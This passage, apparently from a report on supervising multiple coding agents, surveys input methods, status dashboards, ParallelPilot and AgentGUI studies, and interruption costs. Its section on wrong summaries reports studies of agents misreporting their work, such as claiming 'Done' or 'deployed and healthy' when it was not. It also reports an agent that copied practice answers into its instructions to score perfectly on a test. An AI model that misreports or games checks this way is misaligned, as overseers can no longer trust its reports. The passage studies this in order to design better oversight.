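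Dragging icons still takes one movement per robot. A sketch can direct a whole group, which makes it a constant-effort command in Sycara and Lewis's terms. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes users drawing with a fingertip to mark areas for a swarm to explore or avoid.

*Freehand Sketching for End-User Programming of Robot Swarms* (Karam, Kuo and Egerstedt, 2026) describes a system that lets people draw the shape that up to 20 robots should form. The software finds the edges and corners of the drawing, turns them into target points, and removes points that are too close together. It then assigns one robot to each point, minimizing the total distance between robots and their points. As the robots move, they adjust the distances between them to match those in the drawing.

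Robots that check only distances could form a letter "a" backwards, because a shape and its mirror image have the same distances between their points. Karam and colleagues rely on an earlier mathematical result showing that their way of assigning robots to points prevents this. The drawing doesn't fix the formation's exact position or orientation, so the whole formation can still shift or turn. In simulation, an "a" ended up rotated by about 8 degrees.

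Twenty people from a university drew 42 shapes, and the robots formed all of them. The participants rated the system's usability at 84.25 out of 100, where about 68 is average. Most had a science or engineering background. Karam and colleagues didn't test another interface, so the result can't show whether sketching works better than choosing a shape from a menu.

### Whether combined input beats a mouse

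*The Efficiency of Multimodal Interaction for a Map-based Task*, by Cohen, McGee and Clow, compared QuickSet, which takes pen and speech input, with menus. Four military experts each spent half an hour learning each system, then used both to place units, boundaries and obstacles on a map. Placing a unit took an average of about 6 seconds with QuickSet and 21 with menus, including time spent on errors. Repairing an error took about 10 seconds with QuickSet and 40 with menus. All four experts preferred QuickSet.

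Much of the difference came from long menus. One list contained 126 kinds of army company, and users had to scroll to the right one before dragging it onto the map. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that menus can be better for people who don't know what they want, and that a search field might have reduced the scrolling. As with short spoken commands, even saving 15 seconds each time would raise the developer's fan-out only slightly.

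The US Air Force Research Laboratory got a very different result when it let operators choose between mouse, touch and speech. In its first experiment, six people each completed a 20-minute simulated mission, defending a base with six air, ground and sea vehicles. They could call 13 plays with any of the three inputs. Only two people used speech and one used touch, and nobody completed a play correctly by touch. The speech recognizer got about 22% of words wrong. For plays completed correctly, the average times for mouse and speech differed by only 2.5 seconds.

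The laboratory then enlarged the icons slightly, installed a bigger touchscreen and expanded the speech system's vocabulary from 84 words to 322. Eight operators, each with 12 vehicles and 25 plays, completed two hour-long missions. They called plays 388 times, using the mouse for 385, speech for three and touch for none. Two operators who spoke a command forgot to confirm it and went on to other plays, which pushed the average completion time for spoken plays above 14 minutes. Operators also used speech to ask the system questions, such as which vehicle could reach a place fastest.

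Pen and speech helped in QuickSet because users drew a shape and named it at the same time. The Air Force operators usually had to choose a play and a place, which is easy with a mouse. Many of them right-clicked on the map to open a short menu of plays suited to that spot. The developer's job at a desk is closer to the operators' task, since five agents fit on one screen and a mouse can select any of them. Combined input is more useful when the developer wants to show an agent something on a page.

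In *Effects of Touch, Voice, and Multimodal Input on Multiple-UAV Monitoring* (Levulis, Kim and DeLucia, 2016), people supervised three drones in a simulated helicopter mission. Touch, alone or combined with speech, gave better results than speech alone.

Adding another input method can slow people down. In *Omnipotent Virtual Giant for Remote Human-Swarm Interaction* (2019), participants used virtual reality to distribute 50 robots among several tasks. They took longer when they could also place virtual walls than when they could only pick robots up and put them down. The researchers suspected that having two similar methods confused participants.

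In *Empirical Evaluation of Interactive Multimodal Error Correction*, people corrected dictation faster when they switched from speech to another method, such as handwriting or pen gestures. Typing was the fastest method wherever a keyboard was acceptable.

### Agents without a map

All the experiments on controlling groups by pen, touch or combined input used robots, simulated vehicles or military units. None tested a person directing several software agents, so they can't show whether marking up a page, circling tasks, dragging work or approving by phone saves time or prevents mistakes. The argument for using these methods with software agents is based on analogy and on how well each method fits the work.

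**Marking up a page.** Suppose the checkout charges $10.80 for three $3.33 items when the correct total is $10.81. The developer could circle the number on a screenshot and write "one cent too low", which is quicker than describing the page, order and line of the receipt. But the mark shows only where the mistake appears. An item's position was enough to identify it in Bolt's world of coloured shapes, but the checkout number comes from a file that two agents have edited.

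The system therefore has to trace the number to its source and work out which agent is responsible. It should send that agent the marked image, the part of the page under the circle, and the version of the shop the developer was looking at. Without knowing the version, the agent might search for a mistake that another agent has already fixed. The developer also has to say in words how far the change should go, because a circle on one page doesn't show whether the phone version needs the same correction.

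A diagram of the plan is easier to mark up because its lines have a fixed meaning. If an arrow means "finish this first", the developer can draw one from the tax task to the discount task. The system can then show that the discount agent will wait and ask the developer what that agent should do in the meantime.

**Circling tasks on a canvas.** If each agent has a card on a canvas, the developer could circle the discount and tax cards and say "one at a time". Micire's results suggest that people would expect such a gesture once they had three or more agents to select. But robots that stand close together often share a job, while the position of a software agent's card may have nothing to do with its task.

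With five cards in a row, the developer could form 26 different groups of two or more. A simple oval can select only the 10 groups whose cards are next to each other. For any other group, the developer has to draw around the cards in between. The canvas should therefore also let people select cards by tapping them one by one, or place agents that share files next to each other.

The developer could drag the order-total file from the tax agent's card to the discount agent's. This might mean giving the discount agent a copy, handing over control of the file, or transferring the whole task. The discount agent doesn't have the tax agent's history, so if only the file moved, it wouldn't have the reasons for the file's latest changes. After the drop, the system should offer these three choices and summarize what will move.

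Guo and colleagues' table showed both where a robot was and where the user had told it to go, joined by a line. A display of software agents could similarly keep the file on the tax agent's card, marked as moving, until the tax agent has saved its work and the discount agent has received the file. Otherwise the developer might think the handover was complete as soon as they lifted their finger.

A phone suits questions that fit on its screen and have a few clear answers. The records agent's question needs only the number of accounts, an "Archive" button, a "Delete" button, and a way to postpone the decision. Answering it during lunch could save an hour of waiting. The user should judge the discount agent's changes to the order-total file on a larger screen, so the phone should also let them save that request for later.

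An approval should apply only to the action the person saw. If the agent changes its request from deleting 412 accounts to deleting 600 while the developer is reading it, the approval button for the original request should stop working. This wouldn't prevent people from approving requests too readily.

### Where touch goes wrong

The Air Force's touch icons were 6.35 mm across in the first experiment and 7.94 mm in the second, while a US military design standard recommends 15.2 mm. The operators may therefore have refused to use touch more because of the small icons on that screen than because of touch in general. A phone screen 65 mm wide fits only four buttons of the recommended size side by side. It is safer to give "Archive" and "Delete" a row each, with a gap between them.

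A touchscreen can also register an idle hand as a command. Micire noticed that people left their fingers on the table while they thought, which looked the same as a deliberate long press. A gesture can also affect agents the user didn't mean to direct. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025), 31 people guided a swarm on a tablet, and a swipe that freed a trapped robot also pushed every other robot nearby. A dashboard for software agents should make it easy to undo a swipe, and shouldn't use one for anything irreversible.

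Gestures have no visible cue on the screen, and people don't agree on which ones to try. In Micire's study, a one-finger drag accounted for 64% of the gestures for moving robots, but the most common gesture for turning them accounted for only 30%. Designers can expect people to discover dragging, but should provide visible buttons for commands with less obvious gestures.

Reaching for a large screen is tiring over a long shift, and the arm covers part of the display. A mouse needs much smaller movements. The Air Force researchers suggested that reaching would have become a problem if their operators had used touch for an hour.

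Some people can't draw a loop or hold a pen steady, and people who can't see the screen can't circle a task on it. QuickSet's rule that users can do everything with either input is a good basis for accessibility. A software dashboard should extend that rule to the keyboard and to screen readers, which read a display aloud. Touch can also work without sight to some extent. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* describes a screen that changes its surface friction so users can feel where they are on a map and give commands without looking.

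### Choosing an input for each command

The robot and map experiments support drawing shapes and paths, and Micire's study supports letting users select larger groups by drawing a loop around them. The other recommendations for software agents are design judgements that still need testing.

| Kind of command | Example | Suitable input | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select one agent on the screen | Open the records agent | Mouse or touch | The card may move before the tap |
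| Select several agents | Group the discount, tax and help agents | Tap each card, or circle neighbouring ones | A loop may include the wrong agent |
| Describe agents by a condition | "Pause every agent that hasn't run its tests" | Speech or keyboard | The system should list the agents it found |
| Give robots an area, path or formation | "Search here" | Pen or finger, with speech for the action | A sketch may leave the exact place open |
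| Point out a fault on a page | "This total is one cent too low" | Pen or mouse mark, with speech or typing | The fault may come from somewhere else |
| Set the order of tasks | Finish the tax work before the discount work | An arrow on a diagram | The waiting agent may need another task |
| Hand work to another agent | Give the discount agent the order-total file | Drag, then choose what to transfer | The history may not move with the file |
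| Give exact numbers, dates or names | "No order since 5 December 2021" | Keyboard | Speech and handwriting can misread digits |
| Write a long instruction | The message to three agents | Keyboard, or dictation with corrections by keyboard | Dictated text needs checking |
| Stop everything | "Pause all agents" | A large button, or speech when hands are busy | "Stop" must not also mean "cancel" |
| Answer a short question while away | Archive the old accounts | Phone buttons | The request may be out of date |
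| Approve something hard to undo | Delete the old accounts | A click or tap on a button that names the action, next to the details | The button needs space around it |

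## Showing the state of many agents on one display

Before the developer can point at an agent or speak to it, they have to know which one needs attention. An hour into the morning's work, that information is scattered across five sessions. A display that gathers it in one place has to show each agent's task, state, last real progress, blockers, links to other agents' work, and any decision it needs.

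| Agent and task | State | Last real progress | Blocked by | Linked to | Decision needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax: fix the rounding error | Working | 31 of 40 sample orders correct, 9:52 | Nothing | Discount agent, through the order-total file | Which agent edits the file first? |
| Discount: add discount codes | Working | Checkout accepts a test code, 9:47 | Nothing | Tax agent, through the order-total file | Same as above |
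| Records: clean up old accounts | Waiting since 9:38 | Found 412 accounts with no order in five years, 9:38 | The developer's answer | Nothing | Archive or delete? |
| Help: rewrite the help pages | Reports that it has finished | 12 pages rewritten, 9:41 | Review | Discount agent, whose rules one page explains | Accept the pages? |
| Search: find out why search is slow | Working | Traced the delay to one database query, 9:55 | Nothing | Nothing | None |

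The tax and discount agents come first because the longer they keep editing, the more work one of them may have to redo. Leaving the records agent's question unanswered only causes delay. Whether a row should also trigger an alert depends on what the developer is doing.

One word can't describe an agent's state. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), an early draft of a common format for status reports, proposes separate entries for whether an agent is running, whether it is healthy and the status of each of its tasks. The records agent would appear as running, healthy and in need of input. If the search agent used up its budget with the model provider, its task would still be open but its health would be listed as "quota-exhausted". The developer would know to top up the account instead of rewriting the instruction.

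A crashed agent can't report that it has crashed, so under the protocol each agent sends a regular signal to a server. The server marks an agent as unreachable if it receives nothing for 2.5 times the agreed interval, which is 25 seconds for an agent that signals every 10 seconds. The server should keep the agent's last known task visible but mark it as out of date.

This rule misses an agent whose program keeps sending signals after its work has stopped. Gosmar and colleagues add a counter that rises whenever the agent completes a step. If the counter stays the same for too long while a task should be advancing, the server marks the agent as stalled. The records agent wouldn't trigger this, because it is supposed to be waiting.

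A counter of model and tool calls rises with every call, so an agent that tries the same failed repair 20 times looks productive. The table therefore shows each agent's results and when it produced them. If the tax agent's count of correct orders is still 31 at half past ten, the developer has a reason to check on it, even if it seems busy.

The agents are linked in two ways. The discount and tax agents share a file, while the help agent's page on discount codes depends on the discount agent's result, so the developer can't sensibly approve that page until the rules are final. Agents can also interfere with each other without sharing a file. Åberg Kultalahti (2026), in *Why is every agent orchestrator the exact same app?*, points out that agents with separate copies of the code may still compete for the same database. The table shows no link between the records and search agents, but a large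 clean-up of customer accounts could slow down the database that the search agent is timing.

### Three layers of detail

*Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows interface researcher Ben Shneiderman's 1996 rule of showing an overview first and details on demand. Its table fits three dozen projects on a laptop screen, with one row for each, and leaves out nearly everything the agents have done. Hovering over a row shows the project's blocker, its next step and the date of its latest evidence.

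For the developer, the top layer could be a narrow strip above the table with three counters showing two decisions, one review, and no stalled agents. Clicking a counter would filter the table to the matching rows. A line in the margin, labeled with the name of the shared file, would connect the tax and discount rows.

Clicking on the tax agent would open the middle layer in a panel on the right. It would start with the developer's original instruction, since people who return to a session often can't remember what they asked for. Below that, it might read:

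> I changed the order total to round tax once per order. Of 40 sample orders, 31 are now correct, and the nine that fail all use a discount code. I haven't checked refunds yet. The discount agent changed the same file at 9:49.

Each sentence of the summary would link to the bottom layer, the raw record. The second sentence would open the output of the test run, and the last would open the two versions of the file side by side. The record also has every message, command and error in order, in case the summary leaves out something the developer needs.

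At an average reading speed, the developer can read five 25-word overview rows in about half a minute and five 150-word summaries in just over three minutes, while the raw output would take more than an hour. They can therefore read the overview many times a day, a summary when an agent needs their attention, and only the relevant part of the raw output.

### ParallelPilot

Long and colleagues based ParallelPilot's design on their interviews with 14 developers. Eight usually ran three sessions at once. The most each developer had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one who could hand small, separate problems to 20 cloud sessions. Developers mostly started a second agent because they were waiting for the first.

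The interviews yielded five practices, whose initials give the framework its name, PILOT:

- **Plan:** Developers broke the work into smaller tasks, often picked one to follow closely, and wrote down the files, limits and success criteria each agent needed.
- **Isolate:** Eleven of the 14 divided the code or the tasks so that agents wouldn't touch each other's work.
- **Log:** Seven kept text files of decisions and results, which they could read themselves or give to the next session.
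- **Observe:** Ten arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance.
- **Triage:** Developers watched for finished work, questions, errors and unexpected delays. Questions and errors were the signals they most often missed.

ParallelPilot runs alongside a developer's usual coding tools and has three parts. The planning screen takes a list of tasks, uses a language model to find shared files and dependencies, and draws them as a graph. Next to the graph, a timeline assigns the tasks to agents and schedules conflicting ones to run one after another. The user can rearrange the plan by hand or by asking an assistant. In the developer's case, ParallelPilot would probably have scheduled the discount and tax tasks in sequence before either agent started.

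The second part is a logger that keeps three layers much like those above: raw records, a medium-length account of each session, and one-line summaries. A small language model writes the two shorter layers from the session's history, so the user doesn't have to interrupt the agent for a recap.

The dashboard puts tasks in three columns, "Done", "Running Now" and "Next", and updates about every 2.5 seconds. A card turns yellow and blinks if its agent has a question, hits an error or goes quiet for too long. When an agent reports that it has finished, its card turns green but moves to "Done" only after the user has reviewed and confirmed the result. Users can open the agent's terminal from the card to answer its questions.

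Sixteen people from the same company tested the system in August 2026. All had tried running agents in parallel, but 15 of them called themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced. Each worked on two small apps, one for dating and one for shopping, and had 20 minutes per app to complete six tickets (written requests for changes). They used ParallelPilot with GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, for one app and Copilot alone for the other. Long and colleagues varied the order and the pairing of tools and apps.

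| Average result | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents people felt they could comfortably supervise | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Noticed when agents finished, stalled or needed input | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
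| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Found it an effort to keep track of agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control of the agents | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Redirected agents successfully when intervening | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Trusted the output | 4.50 | 4.69 |

The last seven rows are ratings from 1 to 7. With ParallelPilot, tickets per minute rose by 63%, and 14 people finished all six tickets, compared with eight without it. Fourteen people preferred ParallelPilot overall. The changes in control, redirection and trust were not statistically significant. The improvement in knowing what each agent was doing fell just short of significance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

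ParallelPilot made people much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but they did not feel more able to fix the problem. One participant described focusing "less on what each agent is doing but overall progress." Two others had found that checking each session by hand refreshed their memory of it, and the dashboard removed their reason to check. Another called this "giving up my internal representation." Nine of the 16 participants saw no difference in how easy results were to verify, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier with Copilot alone.

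The extra output may come more from the planning screen than from the live display. People whose ratings for planning and coordination improved the most also tended to gain the most in tickets per minute. Better ratings for monitoring correlated with feeling more efficient, but not significantly with finishing more tickets. With only 16 people, these results are suggestive at most. The experiment also compared the whole package with Copilot, so it can't separate the effects of the three parts.

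The study's design could have affected the size of the gain. Before using ParallelPilot, participants watched a five-minute video that also explained the five practices, so some of the benefit may come from that explanation. But six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first said they applied what they had learned when they moved to Copilot alone, which would make the difference look smaller. Participants who finished all six tickets early had no chance to do more. Twenty minutes is also too short to show how well a display helps someone resume a session after a lunch break.

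The study's largest gap is that participants didn't have to review or merge any code. Long and colleagues checked that finished tickets matched changes in the code, but did not measure how well participants understood or verified them. A ticket took about 3.7 minutes with Copilot alone and 2.2 minutes with ParallelPilot. If each ticket also needed 5 minutes of review that participants couldn't do alongside other work, the gain in tickets per minute would shrink from 63% to about 20%. The participants' estimate that they could comfortably supervise four agents also applies only to work without review.

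### AgentGUI and a dashboard for research agents

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the lower layers, which a supervisor needs after noticing a problem. It shows agents as workers in a pixel-art office, each at its own desk. A user starts a task by choosing an empty desk and typing an instruction, and can interrupt an agent or edit its task while it works.

Opening a desk gives several views of the same run. An activity feed uses different visual styles for the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. A chart shows how long the agent spent on each part of the work. A file tab previews what the agent has produced, and a console shows only commands and code. The developer could use the chart to see that the search agent spent 15 minutes installing software, and the console to find the slow command.

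Eight people tested how well these views helped them understand finished runs of 19 to 40 minutes. Each person read one run in AgentGUI and another in the dashboard that comes with Hermes, the open-source agent that did the work. They answered questions about what the agent did, how long it took, what files it made and what went wrong.

With AgentGUI, people took an average of 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the Hermes dashboard. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. AgentGUI saved the most time on questions about output files (74 seconds), followed by questions about time (59 seconds). Both interfaces contained the same kinds of information, so the improvement came from how the record was organized. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in speed, because one participant's score of 50% lowered the Hermes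 average.

The experiment shows that a well-organized record is quicker to search. It doesn't test the office, because participants read one finished run at a time. They also didn't have to notice a problem without a question that pointed to it, or steer an agent afterwards.

AgentGUI also has an automated manager, a language model that compares an agent's files and history with its task and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. In a separate experiment, small models had to produce 15 files from a made-up patient record. One audit raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for one model and from 92% to 98% for the best one. The scoring program checked only whether the files existed, so these figures don't measure whether a desk the manager marks "solved" contains correct work.

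*Managing Multi-Agent Research Systems*, which Kitano, Carlson and colleagues presented at a workshop of the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, describes a dashboard for overseeing research agents. According to Long and colleagues, users couldn't manage the "overwhelming information" from a six-week deployment with just three agents running at once. Kitano's team responded by sorting the agents' records into categories. This supports the case for layers, since even a few agents produce too much for a single stream over six weeks. Measuring how much the categories helped would require a comparison with unsorted records.

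### Grids, boards, timelines, graphs and maps

Åberg Kultalahti, a software developer, complains that nearly every new tool for running coding agents has the same design: a dark sidebar, a terminal for each agent, a viewer for code changes and perhaps a task board. He argues that starting five agents is easy, but reviewing their work and fitting it together is hard, and putting five terminals side by side doesn't help with that. This is one user's opinion, but the interviews for ParallelPilot support it.

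| Layout | Easy to see | Hard to see | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal grid | Exactly what each agent is doing now | Questions, conflicts and anything that has scrolled away | Watching two or three agents closely |
| Task board | Which tasks are waiting, running or done | Why a task is stuck, and which running tasks conflict | Following many separate tasks |
| Timeline | When work started and stopped, and for how long | Whether the work was any good | Catching up after time away |
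| Dependency graph | What must finish first, and which tasks collide | Recent activity, and individual links in a large graph | Planning, and tracing a blockage |
| Map | Groups, and where agents are if places mean something | Exact states and reasons | Simulations, or agents with lasting areas of work |

Five of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed split their main screen among two to four sessions. They caught most changes by glancing across the screen, but the windows became so small that details were easy to miss. Two others stacked their terminals and watched for the spinning symbol on a tab to stop.

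A task board can put questions and reviews in different columns, which separates the waiting records agent from the finished help agent. ParallelPilot instead keeps both kinds of card under "Running Now" and distinguishes them by colour, which works for a handful of cards. Boards can also gather finished work in one place. *TheBotCompany* (2026) describes a system in which agents develop software continuously, with a dashboard that lists the code changes waiting for a decision across all projects, next to each agent's status and the running costs. But a board doesn't show that the discount and tax cards conflict unless the designer marks both.

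A timeline shows gaps in activity that a board showing only the current state would hide. The records agent's bar, for example, would end at 9:38 and be followed by 22 empty minutes. A timeline of planned work is less reliable because nobody knows in advance how long an agent will take. To avoid false precision, ParallelPilot's planning timeline shows the order of tasks in rounds. A task in the second round can start as soon as its own requirements are ready, even if other tasks in the first round are unfinished.

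A dependency graph would make the collision over the order-total file hard to overlook. It should show only the links that exist, because showing every possible connection would make it crowded. It could also hide the search agent until the developer asks to see it.

A map like those in strategy games suits agents that have positions. *GOD* (2026), a control room for simulated societies, shows 22 agents on a plan of a university campus, with a replay, a summary and a command box in the same window. The operator can see which agents are in the park and ask why they are there.

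A map may add little for software agents. AgentGUI shows them in an office, where each agent has a desk in a fixed place that the user can remember. The user can group desks into teams, but the distance between two desks doesn't indicate whether their agents share a file. Zhao and colleagues mention Munder Difflin, which also places agents in an office but shows each one's raw terminal output.

If the map instead placed agents that share files close together, the discount and tax agents would move towards each other during the morning, and the developer would no longer find them in their earlier positions. Keeping the two agents in fixed positions and drawing a line between them gives the same warning, and makes the map an illustrated dependency graph.

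Neither the ParallelPilot study nor the AgentGUI study compared these layouts. For five agents, the table is a reasonable main view because it has room for reasons and decisions as well as states. The developer could switch to the graph before starting new tasks, to the timeline after a break, and to a single terminal when an agent needs close attention.

### When the summary is wrong

Every layer above the raw record requires a choice about what matters, and with agents a language model usually makes that choice. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work and found that 162 of them (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support.

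At that rate, if the errors are independent, all five of the developer's agents will report faithfully about 10% of the time. The rate for any particular agent could be quite different. The sessions came from public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, and some of the false claims were minor, such as a wrong count of to-do items.

Agents rarely invented the work itself. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated what real work had achieved:

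- An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong place, so the change the user wanted had not arrived.
- An agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real program and reported that it should start normally. It froze when the user tried it.

Other reports cited real evidence about the wrong thing. After sending out a repair, one agent described the live version of a program as "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on described the old version, which was still running. A dashboard that relied on the agents' own reports would have shown a green card for all three agents.

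An agent's admission of failure seems more reliable than its report of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, found nine final reports that contradicted the record, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or only partial success contradicted the record. The numbers are small, but a display can reasonably show "I'm stuck" as fact right away and label "finished" as a claim until someone has checked it, as ParallelPilot does.

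Having a second model write the summary removes only part of the risk. ParallelPilot's summaries come from the session history, which includes the agent's own statements. If the tax agent writes "all totals correct" after testing only orders without discounts, a model that condenses the history may repeat the claim and leave out that discounted orders were never tested.

Links to evidence let the developer check such a sentence in seconds. Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of success should name the version it applies to, the conditions of the test, the record that supports it and anything that remains unchecked. For the tax agent, the difference would look like this:

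| Unsupported summary | Summary with evidence |
|---|---|
| "Sales tax fixed. All tests pass." | "Version 14: all 20 sample orders without a discount code are correct (test output, 10:20). Orders with a code: not run since the last change." |

The second version keeps the agent's progress and shows the developer what to ask for next. Yang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether such reports help people make better decisions.

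Software can also check some of the evidence. In Project Progress Desk, an agent that finishes a piece of work files a receipt with the result, the supporting files and the next step. The display accepts the receipt only if the work is on the project's checklist and the files are unchanged and in the right place. A dark bar then grows by the item's share of the project. In one example, 30 test runs made up 30% of a project, so going from 17 to 23 runs added six percentage points. Work without a receipt appears as a dated estimate in a lighter shade.

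The weighting keeps a project from looking finished just because it has passed many checks. One of the team's hardware projects had passed all 30 of its component checks but stood at 25%, because the agents still had to put the parts together and a storage problem was holding up the quality tests. The percentage is only as reliable as the checklist, which is drafted by a different agent from the one that does the work. Ye and colleagues have used the display in their own laboratory since September 2026 and haven't yet compared it with an ordinary project table.

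An unchanged file can still contain a misleading result. In one run in the AgentGUI study, an agent was supposed to improve the instructions for a question-answering model. With the new instructions, the model got a perfect score on the practice questions but only 42% on the final test, because the agent had copied the practice answers into the instructions. The practice score was genuine, so a link to it would not have revealed the problem. A supervisor had to open the instructions to see it, so the display should link to the work as well as to its test results.

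## Deciding when an agent should interrupt the person

The developer can look at a table of agents whenever they like, but an alert pulls them away from whatever they are doing. When something happens in a session, the agent has four options:

| Option | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | A mistake would cost almost nothing | The search agent reads another log file |
| Act and report later | The developer can easily undo the action but may want to know about it | The help agent reorganizes a page |
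| Queue a question | Only the developer can decide, and the decision can wait | The records agent asks whether to archive or delete |
| Interrupt now | Waiting would cost more than the interruption | The tax agent finds that the live shop is charging some customers twice |

### Comparing the costs

One way to choose is to estimate the cost of each option and take the cheapest:

expected cost = probability of error × harm + cost of delay + cost of interruption

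An agent that acts without asking causes no delay or interruption, but nothing reduces its risk of error. Asking the developer first removes much of that risk, but the agent has to wait and the developer has to spend time answering.

This approach goes back to Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, who applied it in 1999 to an email assistant called LookOut. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to arrange a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, whichever had the highest expected value. If asking isn't an option, the rule comes down to one threshold:

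act if the probability that the user wants help > cost of unwanted help / (cost of unwanted help + cost of missing help)

If an unwanted calendar is three times as annoying as having to open one by hand, LookOut should open the calendar only when it is more than 75% sure that the user wants it. If the user is concentrating on something else and an unwanted calendar becomes nine times as annoying as opening one by hand, the threshold rises to 90%. If LookOut can also ask the user, it has two thresholds and asks when the probability falls between them.

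Software can only guess whether someone is concentrating. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013) therefore averages the cost of an alert over the user's possible states. If an alert costs $10 when the user is concentrating and $1 otherwise, and there is a 30% chance that the user is concentrating, its expected cost is $3.70.

Suppose the developer's time is worth $1 a minute. Answering a question takes 1 minute, and an interruption costs another 5 minutes of getting back into the previous task. The next natural break is 40 minutes away, and every minute an agent waits costs 10 cents. Two agents are about to do something that has a 10% chance of being wrong:

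- The help agent wants to reorganize a page. A mistake that nobody notices would cost $20, because later pages would build on it. A one-line report takes 12 seconds to read and lets the developer undo the mistake for $5.
- The search agent wants to pay $900 for a year of a faster search service, with no refunds.

| Option | File edit | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | $2.00 | $90.00 |
| Act and report later | $0.70 | $90.20 |
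| Queue a question | $5.10 | $5.10 |
| Interrupt now | $6.10 | $6.10 |

The help agent should edit the page and report the change, because asking first would be worthwhile only if the agent were wrong at least 98% of the time. The search agent should queue a question, and should pay without asking only if its chance of being wrong is below 0.6%. If slow search were losing the shop $2 a minute in sales, queueing the question would cost $83 and interrupting the person would cost $8, so the search agent should interrupt.

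Real agents rarely have such exact figures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests judging an action by whether someone can reverse it, whom it affects, how confident the agent is, what it costs and whether the agent has done it before. The book recommends approval for every irreversible action, which is too strict for small payments. A 10% chance of wasting $3 is an expected loss of 30 cents, much less than the value of the time a person would spend answering a question. The developer could let agents make small payments without approval, with a daily limit so that they can't make hundreds of them.

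### What an interruption costs

The five minutes in the example are an assumption. Published figures range from seconds to almost half an hour, largely because researchers measure different things.

*Now where was I again?* (Medical Xpress, 2009) describes a Cardiff University experiment in which people did a simple seven-step task on a computer. Even a five-second interruption slowed their next step.

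The often-quoted figure of 23 minutes and 15 seconds is at the high end. Gloria Mark, whose research produced it, said in a Gallup interview that it is the average time people took to return to interrupted work, counting only work they resumed the same day. They usually did about two other tasks in between, so the figure doesn't mean that people need 23 minutes to regain their concentration.

Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged how 27 office workers used their computers for two weeks. When an email alert arrived, people switched to their email within 15 seconds 41% of the time. They spent an average of nine and a half minutes on email and other programs before returning to any of the windows they had left. After an immediate switch, they took another sixteen and a half minutes to become active in the original task again. For instant messages,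 the averages were eight and eleven minutes. After 27% of alerts, people went more than two hours without returning to the window they had just been using.

These times varied greatly, and people did some useful work during them. They might also have checked their email even without an alert. The study supports the claim that a short interruption often leads to a long detour more strongly than the claim that each alert wastes 26 minutes.

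It also reports that people took significantly longer to return to mostly hidden windows than to mostly visible ones. An agent's question should therefore appear beside the developer's work instead of covering it. People also hurried to finish paragraphs before they switched, so a question that waits at the edge of the screen gives the developer time to finish a thought.

Agents can break up a person's attention without sending any alerts. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 people who used agents to make videos or build small web tools. Half of the waits lasted less than about 75 seconds, but without extra support, people left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of their waiting time in other tabs. A side panel that showed the agent's decisions and let people discuss the same task reduced that share to 13%, but it also increased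 their mental workload. A supervisor with five agents can use a wait to answer another agent, so keeping the supervisor on one page isn't always an improvement.

### Switching between unrelated agents

A question is probably more disruptive when it is unrelated to the person's current work. If the developer is working on discount codes when the tax agent asks a question, they already have the rounding rule, the order-total file and the sample orders in mind. If the search agent asks instead, the developer has to recall a database query and what the agent has tried, then reconstruct the discount problem afterwards.

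In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), forty-eight people played a human resources manager answering a set of emails. About every two minutes, a "supervisor" interrupted by phone or instant message. Some questions were about human resources, and others were unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party. The experiment did not find a difference in how long people took between the two kinds of question.

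| Kind of interruption | Time on emails, without the interruptions | Stress, from 1 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 minutes | 6.9 |
| Same subject | 20.3 minutes | 9.5 |
| Different subject | 20.6 minutes | 9.1 |

People worked faster when they were interrupted. They wrote shorter emails and didn't make more mistakes, but they felt more stress, frustration and time pressure. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose.

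Their result may not apply to agents, because working out how many hot dogs to buy doesn't require remembering an hour of someone else's work. *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (2018) concludes that the disruption most likely depends on context, and one developer in its survey said that switching to exchange ideas on the same project could be productive. The case for greater disruption rests on people's own accounts and on how much they have to recall, while the best controlled comparison found no extra time.

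Grouping questions by project is still sensible because it takes little effort. Showing the agent's summary next to its question would also mean the developer has less to remember.

### Why people stop reading permission prompts

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving."

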